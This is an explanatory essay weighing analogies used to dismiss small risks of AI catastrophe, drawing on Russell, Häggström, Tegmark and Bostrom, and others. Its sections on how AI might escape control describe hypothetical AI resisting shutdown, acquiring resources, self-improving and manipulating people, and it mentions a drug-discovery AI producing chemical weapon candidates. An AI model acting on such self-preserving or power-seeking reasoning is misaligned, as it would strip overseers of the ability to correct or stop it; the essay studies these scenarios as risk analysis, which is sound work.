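# Small probabilities of AI catastrophe: when they warrant concern, and how to judge the analogies used to dismiss them

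## What is claimed when a small risk of AI catastrophe is dismissed

Some AI researchers believe that future AI systems could cause harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Others consider the chance too small to deserve planning, and some of them argue by comparison that many disasters are possible and sensible people do not prepare for every one. Judging such a dismissal requires some knowledge of AI and of decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), as well as checking whether the comparison is fair.

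Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, described one of these comparisons in 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*. He founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which announced the interview in *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (9 December 2018). Fridman asked why most people who work closely on AI were unconcerned. Russell replied that he had collected a long list of reasons from very able AI scientists. One was that superhuman AI could in theory destroy the world, but so could a black hole that materialised right next to the Earth. Russell granted that the black hole was possible, though extremely unlikely, but called the analogy "completely bogus". If all the physicists on Earth were working to put a black hole into near-Earth orbit, he said, anyone would ask them, "Is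 that going to be safe? What if you succeed?" In his view, the AI community had refused to ask itself the same questions.

Russell did not name the scientist, so the argument comes to us from someone who thinks little of it, and the scientist may have put it better. Russell later put it better himself. In *The Future of AI*, the slides for a Berkeley course in spring 2021, he has the sceptic say that we do not worry about species-ending but highly unlikely events such as black holes appearing in near-Earth orbit, so why worry about superintelligent AI? On the podcast he mentions only that both events are possible, which is true of almost anything. On the slide he adds that the black hole is very improbable and that people are right not to worry about it, and without those two additions there is hardly an argument to assess.

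A similar analogy to the black hole one has a known author, the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Russell's October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes Ng comparing worry about superintelligent machines to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng's comparison is mainly about distance in time, while the black hole is about improbability, but both are dismissive analogies because they compare AI to a risk that people rightly ignore, as a reason to ignore AI as well.

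### Three claims in one sentence

The sceptic on Russell's slide claims that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, that it is reasonable to ignore a probability that small, and that AI resembles the black hole in whatever way makes it reasonable to ignore the black hole. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and no single kind of evidence bears on all three.

The claim that the probability is tiny is an empirical one. Supporting it takes evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast that is changing, whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, and what they would do if they began to lose control. The strangeness of a scenario is poor evidence because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. People who worry about AI can make the opposite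 mistake of thinking a disaster is probable because films have made it easy to picture.

Whether people may ignore a tiny probability is a different question, and no measurement of AI systems could settle it. An answer needs a rule for how small is small enough, and reasons for the rule. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The title is his proposed slogan for this rule. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers an opposing thought, that a species, like a person, may live better if it does not fret about very small risks. It also weighs an "argument of dominant risk", which uses a large natural danger, such as an asteroid impact, as the standard for acceptable risk. Many thoughtful people find some version of that argument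 reasonable, while equally thoughtful people find it irrational, since living with one danger seems a poor reason to take on another that could easily be avoided.

The comparison between AI and the black hole needs a different kind of check, which is to say why it is right to ignore the black hole and then see whether the same reason applies to AI. The reason might be that the probability is low, and that this alone is enough, that no precaution would be useful, or that nobody is trying to make it happen. Russell's reply addresses the last reason.

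If a sceptic had good independent evidence that an AI catastrophe was wildly improbable, and a sound rule for ignoring such odds, the black hole comparison would add nothing to the argument. Comparisons like this matter when the evidence or the rule is missing, because a listener who agrees about the black hole is likely to conclude that an AI catastrophe is just as improbable and can also be ignored, without having seen a case for either claim. Showing that the comparison fails only removes one reason for thinking the risk tiny. Even if Russell is right about the physicists, that doesn't make an AI catastrophe more probable.

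Some people dismiss the risk without making these claims. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, argued similarly that present problems deserve full attention and that many predictions about AI's future capabilities are speculative. This is largely a complaint about how people divide their attention, and it could be fair even if the risk of catastrophe were considerable. Price replies that sensible regulation must address both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit later choices.

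Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Russell told Fridman that researchers engage in motivated cognition, believing what they would like to be true, because it is unsettling to think that their own work might end the human race. The *Nature* editors suggested that talk of all-powerful machines suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Either suspicion might be correct, but neither is evidence about how probable a catastrophe is. Price recommends that decision makers disregard such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

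### Catastrophe, superintelligence, probability and loss

A *catastrophe* here means harm on a global scale. An *existential catastrophe* is the extreme case, which ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The boundary is partly moral, since *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) counts an AI risk as existential if it matters morally at least as much as human extinction. The distinction matters for the black-hole argument because the black hole would kill everyone. Showing that extinction is too unlikely to worry about would not rule out an AI disaster that killed several million people.

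*Superintelligence* means an AI system that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at Go does not qualify, because Go is only one task.

We have no data on how often superintelligence ruins civilisations, so any number for the risk is a *subjective probability*, a figure from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.1 expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Two informed people may give different figures, but each figure should change when new evidence arrives, and the probabilities that the event will and will not happen must add up to 1. Engineers of ordinary machines can face a similar lack of data. Price recalls the engineers who warned against launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, the day before it exploded and killed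 its crew of seven. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-100 chance of losing a crew of seven has an expected loss of 0.07 deaths. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 800 deaths, more than ten thousand times as much, although the probability is a hundred thousand times smaller. The figure of 800 is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which no one does. Expected loss can be used to compare risks of different sizes, but decision theorists disagree about how far it should govern decisions when the probability is extremely small.

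### Why some researchers expect trouble and others do not

The worry begins with how engineers build AI. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. They cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a machine far more capable than its makers could wreck whatever is missing. Such a machine might also be hard to turn off. It would do badly at almost any objective once it was off, so it would have a reason to prevent that even without fearing death. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) discusses a short version of the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both are true,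 a superintelligence might have goals that leave no room for people, and people could not stop it. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world, including humans, into paperclips.

Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. A report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, held that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, saw no reason for machines to have a self-preservation instinct unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. Russell quotes all four views in his article in order to rebut them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael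 Cannon made a more careful objection in 2021. They noticed that the argument's two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about escaping human control concerns *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics, while the premise about goals concerns only skill at achieving a goal one already has. A machine with general intelligence might conclude that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and give up the goal.

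Häggström answers that the machine would have to judge any new goal by its present one, the only standard it has. If asked whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would work out which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. He admits that this answer fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist but cannot rule them out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero.

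### How low is "low"?

Words such as "unlikely" and "remote" cover an enormous range of probabilities, as a few figures illustrate. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell gave one in a billion as the strict end of a range, apparently for the risk that society should tolerate, and added that present AI systems were 100,000 to a million times "too dangerous to allow". Price assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. NASA's managers said that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while engineers at the agency, whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* accident, put the risk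 at about 1 in 100 launches. The highest figure is Häggström's own estimate of around 10% for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years.

| Probability | What the figure describes | Expected deaths if the event would kill 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | Strict end of Russell's range for a tolerable risk | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | Serious accident on one commercial flight (Price) | 800 |
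| 1 in 100,000 | Loss of a Space Shuttle, according to NASA managers | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Loss of a Space Shuttle, according to NASA engineers | 80 million |
| 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years (Häggström) | 800 million |

Two of the figures are levels of risk that someone was prepared to accept or aim for, and the others are estimates of a risk that exists. The units also differ. A 1 in 10 million chance of a serious accident is very good for a passenger on a single flight, but with 100,000 flights a day it means one such accident about every hundred days. Häggström's figure covers the whole planet for a century. The Shuttle rows are a reason not to trust any one estimate, since managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand over the same machine.

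The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of a hundred million, yet "theoretically possible" describes every row. Häggström is wary of saying only that the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is nonzero, because "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", which is not what he means. The scientist in Russell's anecdote relied on the same ambiguity when he called both the AI and black hole disasters theoretically possible, treating them as comparable before anyone had estimated the probability of the AI one.

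People who differ widely over the probability can still agree about what to do. *Book Review* (2020), a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, repeats a joke from the book's chapter on the debate, in which sceptics and believers recommend the same things in a different order: no panic, no ban on AI research, and a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary problems. The joke is now out of date, because some believers do want a ban. In October 2025 Russell was among some 800 signatories of a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers could do it safely, and in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". A sceptic who would happily pay for a few researchers may well refuse a ban, so the burden of the precaution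 now matters more to the argument.

The comparison should come first because it can make the other two claims seem better supported than they are. Russell's question to the imaginary physicists comes next, along with the record of real physicists and biologists who had to ask whether their own work was safe. It is worth estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and how likely that estimate is to be wrong, only after covering these. The remaining questions are whether anyone may ignore a probability of that size, how much precaution it would justify, and what AI developers actually check.

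## Checking whether an analogy fits

In an argument by analogy, the speaker notes that two things are alike in some known ways and that one has a further feature, then concludes that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form in much the same way, and the black-hole argument fits it. A black hole beside the Earth and an AI catastrophe are both possible in theory, neither has happened, and either might kill everyone. People are right to ignore the black hole, so the sceptic concludes that they can ignore AI as well.

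A bad analogy can have the same form as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "is the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines of equal length to do so. Philosophers have not found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, though they have proposed some useful tests.

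In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with one column for each case. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets fits this format. Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, turn on their axes and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, so Mars may too. The rows match well, but Hesse also required a causal link between the features in each column, so we would need to ask, for example, whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. She rejected an analogy if the second case lacked something essential to the first.

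The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that requiring a known cause is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the electricity in his laboratory. He based the prediction on twelve resemblances, without a known cause. Paul Bartha's looser version, from 2010, requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the features the two cases share and the one the speaker wants to transfer. It also requires that no critical difference would break that connection in the new case.

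In Dedre Gentner's influential theory, a good analogy matches relations, such as what causes what, and surface resemblance matters little. But surface resemblance strongly affects which analogies people remember. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked people to argue a case by comparing an invented situation with something else. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a scene in a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not. Black holes and rogue machines both appear in films about the end of the world, which may be enough to make people think of one when somebody mentions the other.

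Matching the relations doesn't guarantee a sound analogy either. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so they might also live on Mars. Today's frozen Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but ancient Mars was the more promising place for life because cold makes life less likely.

These ideas suggest a procedure in four steps:

1. **State what the speaker wants to carry over.** "We can ignore it" might mean that an event is improbable, that it is far off, or that nobody could do anything about it.
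2. **List what makes the familiar case safe to ignore.** Leave out features that have no bearing on this, such as how strange the event sounds.
3. **Check each item on the list in the AI case.** There will always be other differences between the two cases, and they don't matter.
4. **Say what survives.** An analogy that cannot support its original conclusion may still support a weaker one.

Some analogies aim to alarm people rather than reassure them. For those, the list should contain whatever makes the familiar case dangerous.

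### Why it is safe to ignore the black hole

The sceptic argues that an AI catastrophe, like the black hole, is possible but too improbable to plan for. That is certainly true of the black hole, mostly for physical reasons.

Any object becomes a black hole if squeezed into a sphere smaller than its *Schwarzschild radius*, r = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the object's mass and c is the speed of light. For the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, the formula gives roughly 9 millimetres. The Earth's radius is about 6,370 kilometres, so the planet would have to shrink by a factor of about 700 million in every direction, to about the size of a grape.

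No known process could compress matter that far anywhere near the Earth. Very massive stars can collapse into black holes under their own weight, but a planet would have to reach a much higher density. The Schwarzschild radius grows in proportion to mass, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the density needed to form a black hole falls with the square of the object's mass. Matter as dense as an atomic nucleus becomes a black hole once about three Suns' worth of it is in one place. The Earth has about a millionth of that mass, so it would have to be about a trillion times denser than an atomic nucleus. Physicists have speculated that small black holes formed just after the Big Bang, when densities were extremely high, but those conditions ended long ago.

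This covers only the processes that physicists know about. The Earth's survival for billions of years does not show that unknown destructive processes are rare, as Tegmark and Bostrom explain in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if something wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the inhabitants of a very lucky planet would look back on an unbroken history. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) agrees that the Earth's survival is not sufficient evidence of safety, because we might live in a universe with dangerous laws and have been exceedingly lucky so far.

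The other planets are better evidence, since people would probably still be here if one of them had collapsed. A planet that had turned into a black hole would keep pulling on its neighbours, and astronomers would detect the pull. Tegmark and Bostrom note that this has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. Excluding the Earth, that is seven planets and about 32 billion planet-years without a collapse. If each planet had a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing every year, the probability of no collapses in that time would be e⁻³², or roughly one in a hundred trillion. The calculation assumes that another planet's collapse would not have destroyed the Earth as well. In case it would have, Tegmark and Bostrom also point to planets around other stars, which must still exist because astronomers have seen them pass in front of their stars.

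Their overall limit, at most one catastrophe per billion years for a habitable planet, is less strict because it has to cover *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill any observers the moment it reached them. For this they rely on how late in the universe's history the Earth formed. A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, calls this a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the date. The objection is serious for vacuum decay, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the other planets, which is what matters for black holes.

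Three more items belong on the list. First, the rate does not rise with time, because the laws of physics and the contents of the solar system are much the same this century as last. Tegmark and Bostrom treat the rate as constant and expect it to vary by only about 10% over billions of years. Second, nobody is trying to put a black hole beside the Earth, and nobody would know how. (Whether particle colliders might make microscopic ones by accident is a separate question, which physicists have investigated.) Third, there is no precaution for a government to take.

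### How AI compares

Nobody can describe how a black hole would appear beside the Earth, but the usual account of how AI might escape human control has definite steps. It starts with an AI system that has a flawed objective and resists being turned off, both of which worry Russell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that almost any final goal would give the system a reason to acquire resources and become more intelligent. If it could improve its own design, it might do so repeatedly and soon far surpass people. By the time they tried to correct it, it might be able to anticipate whatever they did.

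People can dispute each of these steps, and nobody has observed the whole sequence, but none of them requires conditions like those inside a collapsing star.

The paper also describes a route to catastrophe through accident or misuse, which doesn't require superintelligence. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A list of molecules is a long way from a global catastrophe, since someone would still have to make and spread them, but that AI system already exists.

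Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that all the doomsday scenarios "involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments that is itself strongly on the worried side. Shermer is right that long chains are fragile. If a disaster needs five things to go wrong, and each has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it is 1 in 100,000. These numbers are made up, and there can also be several routes to the same disaster. But 1 in 100,000 is still a hundred times the most that Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one per billion years would allow over a century. To show that the risk from AI is as small as the risk from the black hole, a sceptic would have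 to identify a step that is very nearly impossible.

AI and black holes in near-Earth orbit differ much more clearly in how much effort people are putting into creating them. In 2019 Russell wrote that people were already devoting huge scientific and technical resources to making AI more capable, and several large companies now say they aim to build superhuman AI. The October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence had an obvious audience. A similar letter about black holes would not, because nobody is trying to create them in near-Earth orbit.

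AI development receives heavy funding, while no one has ever funded an effort to put a black hole next to the Earth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites the 2024 AI Index Report, which put funding for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, so by 2026 that figure is mainly useful as an early data point.

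The trend is different too, and some sceptics accept this. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely. But they call the speed of AI's progress impressive, though they note that robotics is developing much more slowly, and they suppose for the sake of argument that AI's progress leads to superintelligence. When a technology changes this fast, its past safety is a poor guide to its future safety. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not apply in general to disasters of human origin, such as those that a new technology makes possible.

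The last item is whether people can take precautions. With AI, they can test systems, restrict their use or decline to build some of them, though these measures might be expensive or useless. Richards and colleagues themselves support some research into the risk.

So every reason for ignoring the black hole is either missing or in dispute in the AI case. The comparison is still a good reply to anyone who argues that we must prepare for AI destroying humanity merely because it could happen, since the black hole could destroy humanity too and we need not prepare for it.

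People who worry about AI do sometimes argue from mere possibility. Yampolskiy complains that those who think superintelligence is too far off to matter ignore "a non-zero possibility" of its arriving sooner. But there is also a non-zero possibility of a black hole beside the Earth. His other reply is better because it gives a reason for concern, which is that making AI safe might take even longer than making it superintelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a plausible hypothesis, which people have some grounds to take seriously, from the many ideas that are merely possible. The usual account of how AI escapes control offers such grounds. They may turn out to be bad, but a sceptic has to show that they are, which the black hole analogy doesn't do.

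### Mars, calculators and a clean record

Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to "overpopulation on the planet Mars" implies that it is too early to worry about AI. It is too early to worry about crowding on Mars because nobody lives there, and moving billions of people would take a gigantic effort that nobody has begun. Crowding would also build up slowly and visibly, and people could stop sending ships at any point.

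The first two of these clearly fail for AI, because the effort is under way and people already use its products. It is harder to say whether a dangerous AI would arrive slowly and in plain view. Yampolskiy lists as a common objection the belief in a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually enough to leave years for preparation, and he concedes that nobody knows how fast it would go. Richards and colleagues give the best case for expecting a warning. They argue that an AI that could do without people would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and that people could intervene at each stage of building them. If they are right, Ng's comparison is reasonable advice to keep watch and not to panic, but it is worse advice if an AI could do great harm earlier, for instance by manipulating people into acting for it. Richards and colleagues mention this possibility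 too, and propose addressing it by working on the manipulation and scams that AI already makes possible.

Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He also thinks the comparison persuades us because we assume nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas people are trying very hard to build more capable AI. He suggests that a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

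This replacement analogy should be tested the same way. People without air on Mars would certainly die, whereas a catastrophe from superintelligent AI is not certain. Russell also wrote that people had given "very little thought" to what happens if AI research succeeds, but that soon needed qualifying. By 2021, Yampolskiy could cite AI safety centres at several leading universities, including Berkeley and Oxford, and safety work at companies. The analogy still supports the point that anyone pursuing a goal this large should plan for what happens if they reach it.

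Russell thinks two other arguments, one about calculators and one about the historical record, hardly merit refutation. He attributes them to well-known AI researchers, whom he does not name. According to *Book Review*, his book puts such arguments in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". As with the black hole, readers have only an opponent's one-sentence version of each argument, so it is worth looking for the best reading.

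The calculator argument is that superhuman AI is no cause for worry, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. A calculator is safe because it has one narrow skill, does nothing until someone presses a key, and has no goal that switching it off would frustrate. The comparison fails for the AI that people worry about, which would have many skills and pursue an objective over long periods. Developers are deliberately building systems with more of both properties. The comparison does show that superhuman performance at a single task is no sign of danger, which is a fair reply to anyone alarmed only because a program has beaten the world champion at chess or Go.

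The other argument is the induction that because no machine has ever killed millions of people, none ever will. The premise is true only of machines acting without human direction, since people have killed millions using machines. The conclusion is also far too strong, because if something has never happened, we can conclude at most that it is rare under the conditions that have held so far. In July 1945 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but the next month one destroyed Hiroshima.

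Induction from a past record works for the planets because seven of them went through billions of years under unchanging physical laws, and the next century will be like the earlier ones in every way that matters. But past machines were not superintelligent, so their record is evidence about similar machines and only weak evidence about very different ones.

The bias in the Earth's own record that Tegmark and Bostrom described only partly affects this argument. Nobody would be here to record a machine that had killed everyone, but survivors would have recorded one that killed several million people, so the absence of such an event is evidence about past machines. The induction is therefore some evidence against the claim that existing kinds of machine are likely to cause a disaster short of extinction, but almost none against an extinction caused by something new.

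### Analogies that are meant to alarm

*Book Review* praises Russell's skill at dismissing sophisticated arguments with a well-placed metaphor. But a good metaphor can lead people to dismiss a sound argument just as quickly, so the analogies favoured by people worried about AI need the same checks as those used to dismiss their concerns.

Russell asks what we would do if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. We would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. He uses the analogy to argue that a distant threat can call for immediate work. The asteroid is alarming because it is definitely coming, on a known date, and would do enormous damage. Nobody has made a comparable observation of a dangerous AI, and people disagree about whether one will exist, when, and whether it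 would be hard to control. Astronomers would also know what they had to deflect, while AI researchers may have to prepare for a system whose design they cannot yet foresee.

Richards and colleagues use asteroids to argue the other way. A large impact is a known threat to the species and has happened before, yet societies spend relatively little on preventing one, because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They are describing an undetected asteroid, while Russell's has already been detected. Which case is closer to AI depends on how probable an AI catastrophe is, so neither analogy can be used to establish that probability. Russell's example does show that a threat being decades away is not enough, by itself, to justify waiting.

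The gorilla comparison is about control. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends largely on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Humans might be in the same position relative to superintelligent machines. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied with a similar point about chimpanzees. He said that they probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this is of little help to them, since they survive only because humans allow it.

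Richards and colleagues object that intelligence does not decide whether one species wipes out another. Late in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than a plant. Richards and colleagues argue that species destroy others by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its electricity, materials and chips. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity, as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

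The plants are a weaker counterexample than they look. They show that a species can destroy others without being intelligent, but intelligence could still be a great advantage. They also destroyed other species without hostility, as a side effect of growing, and researchers worried about AI expect something similar from a system that pursues the wrong objective. The point about dependence is much better, because AI now needs people in a way that humans never needed gorillas, but it holds only while AI remains dependent. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if the whole supply chain ran without human labour, though they consider such an economy unlikely for the foreseeable future.

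Another difference is that people design AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Sceptics therefore object, as Yampolskiy records, that an AI is not a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly told a newspaper in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the value that killing everyone is wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which quotes her, also gives the standard reply, that people can specify a goal that is not what they really want. Its example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The gorilla comparison is still a reason to think that control is at stake when people create something more intelligent than themselves, but it does not show that they would lose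 control or that losing it would mean extinction.

The alien comparison supposes that a far more advanced civilisation has sent a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. The argument is that humanity would surely start preparing, so it should prepare for superintelligent AI too. The aliens are alarming because they are more capable than we are, nobody on Earth has had any say in what they want, and the message proves they are coming. Without the message, an alien arrival is much like the black hole. Tegmark and Bostrom include a hostile race of space-colonising robots in their list of possible catastrophes unrelated to human activity. For AI we have forecasts instead of a message, and sceptics dispute those forecasts. AI developers also choose what to build and how to train it, and they could stop, whereas nobody could stop the aliens from coming.

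In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to picturing AI as a creature, which he calls a religious way of thinking that harms engineering. He imagines cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out in one version by terrorists or disaffected teenagers and in the other by an AI program. He sees no important difference between the two, because the danger lies in the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to control the drones in either case. This is good advice about drones, and it identifies a real weakness in the alien comparison, which directs attention to the visitor's mind and away from anything people could regulate. But the controller matters if it can find other actuators when the first ones are taken away, or persuade people to act for it. Lanier also relied on the fact that no AI was good enough to run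 such a scheme "for the time being", meaning in 2014.

The alien comparison supports only a conditional claim. If something more capable than humanity were really on its way, it would be sensible to prepare even without knowing whether it was hostile.

### Results, and signs of misuse

| Analogy | Conclusion to carry over | Main difference in the AI case | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole beside the Earth | Too improbable to plan for | People are working towards superhuman AI, and a route to disaster has been proposed | Bare possibility is no reason to prepare |
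| Overpopulation on Mars (Ng) | Too early to worry | The effort has begun, and warning may be short | A slow, visible problem can wait |
| Moving to Mars without planning for air (Russell) | Builders are ignoring what success would bring | Disaster is not certain, and some people are planning | Plan for success before reaching it |
| Calculators | Superhuman machines are harmless | AI can have broad skills and pursue goals | One superhuman skill is not dangerous in itself |
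| No machine has killed millions | It cannot happen | Future machines may be unlike past ones | Some evidence about existing kinds of machine |
| Asteroid due in 2069 (Russell) | Start work now | Nobody has detected the threat or knows its date | Distance in time is not enough to justify waiting |
| Gorillas and humans | The less intelligent species loses control | People design AI, and for now it depends on them | Control is at stake; extinction does not follow |
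| Alien arrival | Prepare for a superior intelligence | There is no message, and people could stop | If one is coming, prepare before knowing its intentions |

Signs that an analogy is being misused often appear early. The speaker may refuse to say what the comparison is supposed to establish, or may defend a claim about probability and then, when challenged, turn out to have meant timing. The two cases may share only a dramatic ending. A small change to the familiar case may also reverse the conclusion. For example, a comparison to an asteroid strike no longer supports dismissing AI risk if astronomers have detected the asteroid.

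The most common fault among these eight analogies is choosing a familiar case that assumes an answer to the disputed question. The asteroid and alien analogies start from the assumption that the threat is on its way, and the Mars and black hole analogies start from the assumption that nobody is on Mars or making black holes.

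## Asking a research community whether its goal is safe

Russell's reply to the black hole analogy changes one fact about it. In his version the black hole does not turn up by chance, because every physicist on Earth is working to put it there. Nobody would need to estimate a probability before telling those physicists to find out whether it was safe. The *research-community test* extends this thought to other fields. A field should check whether reaching its goal is safe if four conditions hold:

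1. People are pursuing the goal deliberately.
2. They could plausibly succeed.
3. Success could do great harm that nobody could reverse.
4. A check is possible, and cheap beside what is at stake.

Russell's example depends on all four conditions, though he didn't list them. Deliberate pursuit matters because long odds against something happening by accident are no comfort once capable people are working to remove the obstacles. It also means there is somebody to ask, who could stop. The condition of plausible success rules out a club trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. The condition of irreversible harm rules out most research, including the search for a cure for cancer, since doctors can withdraw a drug that turns out to hurt patients. The condition about burden is included because checking is usually much less of a burden than stopping, as the physicists could spend a year on calculations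 and then go ahead.

AI researchers are pursuing their goal deliberately and could plausibly reach it. Even LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. People disagree mainly about whether success could do irreversible harm, and whether anyone can usefully check this yet.

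A field that meets the conditions has a duty to check for harm, but the harm may still be improbable. Airlines inspect their planes although nearly all of them are sound, and the physicists might calculate that their black hole was harmless. If the physicists refused to check, the black hole would be no more dangerous, but outsiders would have less reason to believe them when they called it safe.

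LeCun accepts something close to this principle. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). But builders will only realise this in time if somebody has checked whether it is safe.

### "What if we succeed?"

Russell and Peter Norvig raised this question in the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), whose last chapter has a short section headed "What if we do succeed?" On the podcast in 2018, Russell suggested that AI researchers had at first avoided the question because success seemed too hard to achieve.

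He returned to it in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). He writes that the field's long-term goal has always been general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task that people do well. In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Yet Russell finds that the AI literature seldom considers what would happen if the field succeeded. One exception he notes is Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

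The essay also explains why researchers are unlikely to stop voluntarily. Russell imagines general-purpose AI giving everyone on Earth a standard of living that would be respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he calculates the present value of the extra income as $13.5 quadrillion at a 5% discount rate. He concludes that the momentum appears unstoppable, which makes the question more urgent.

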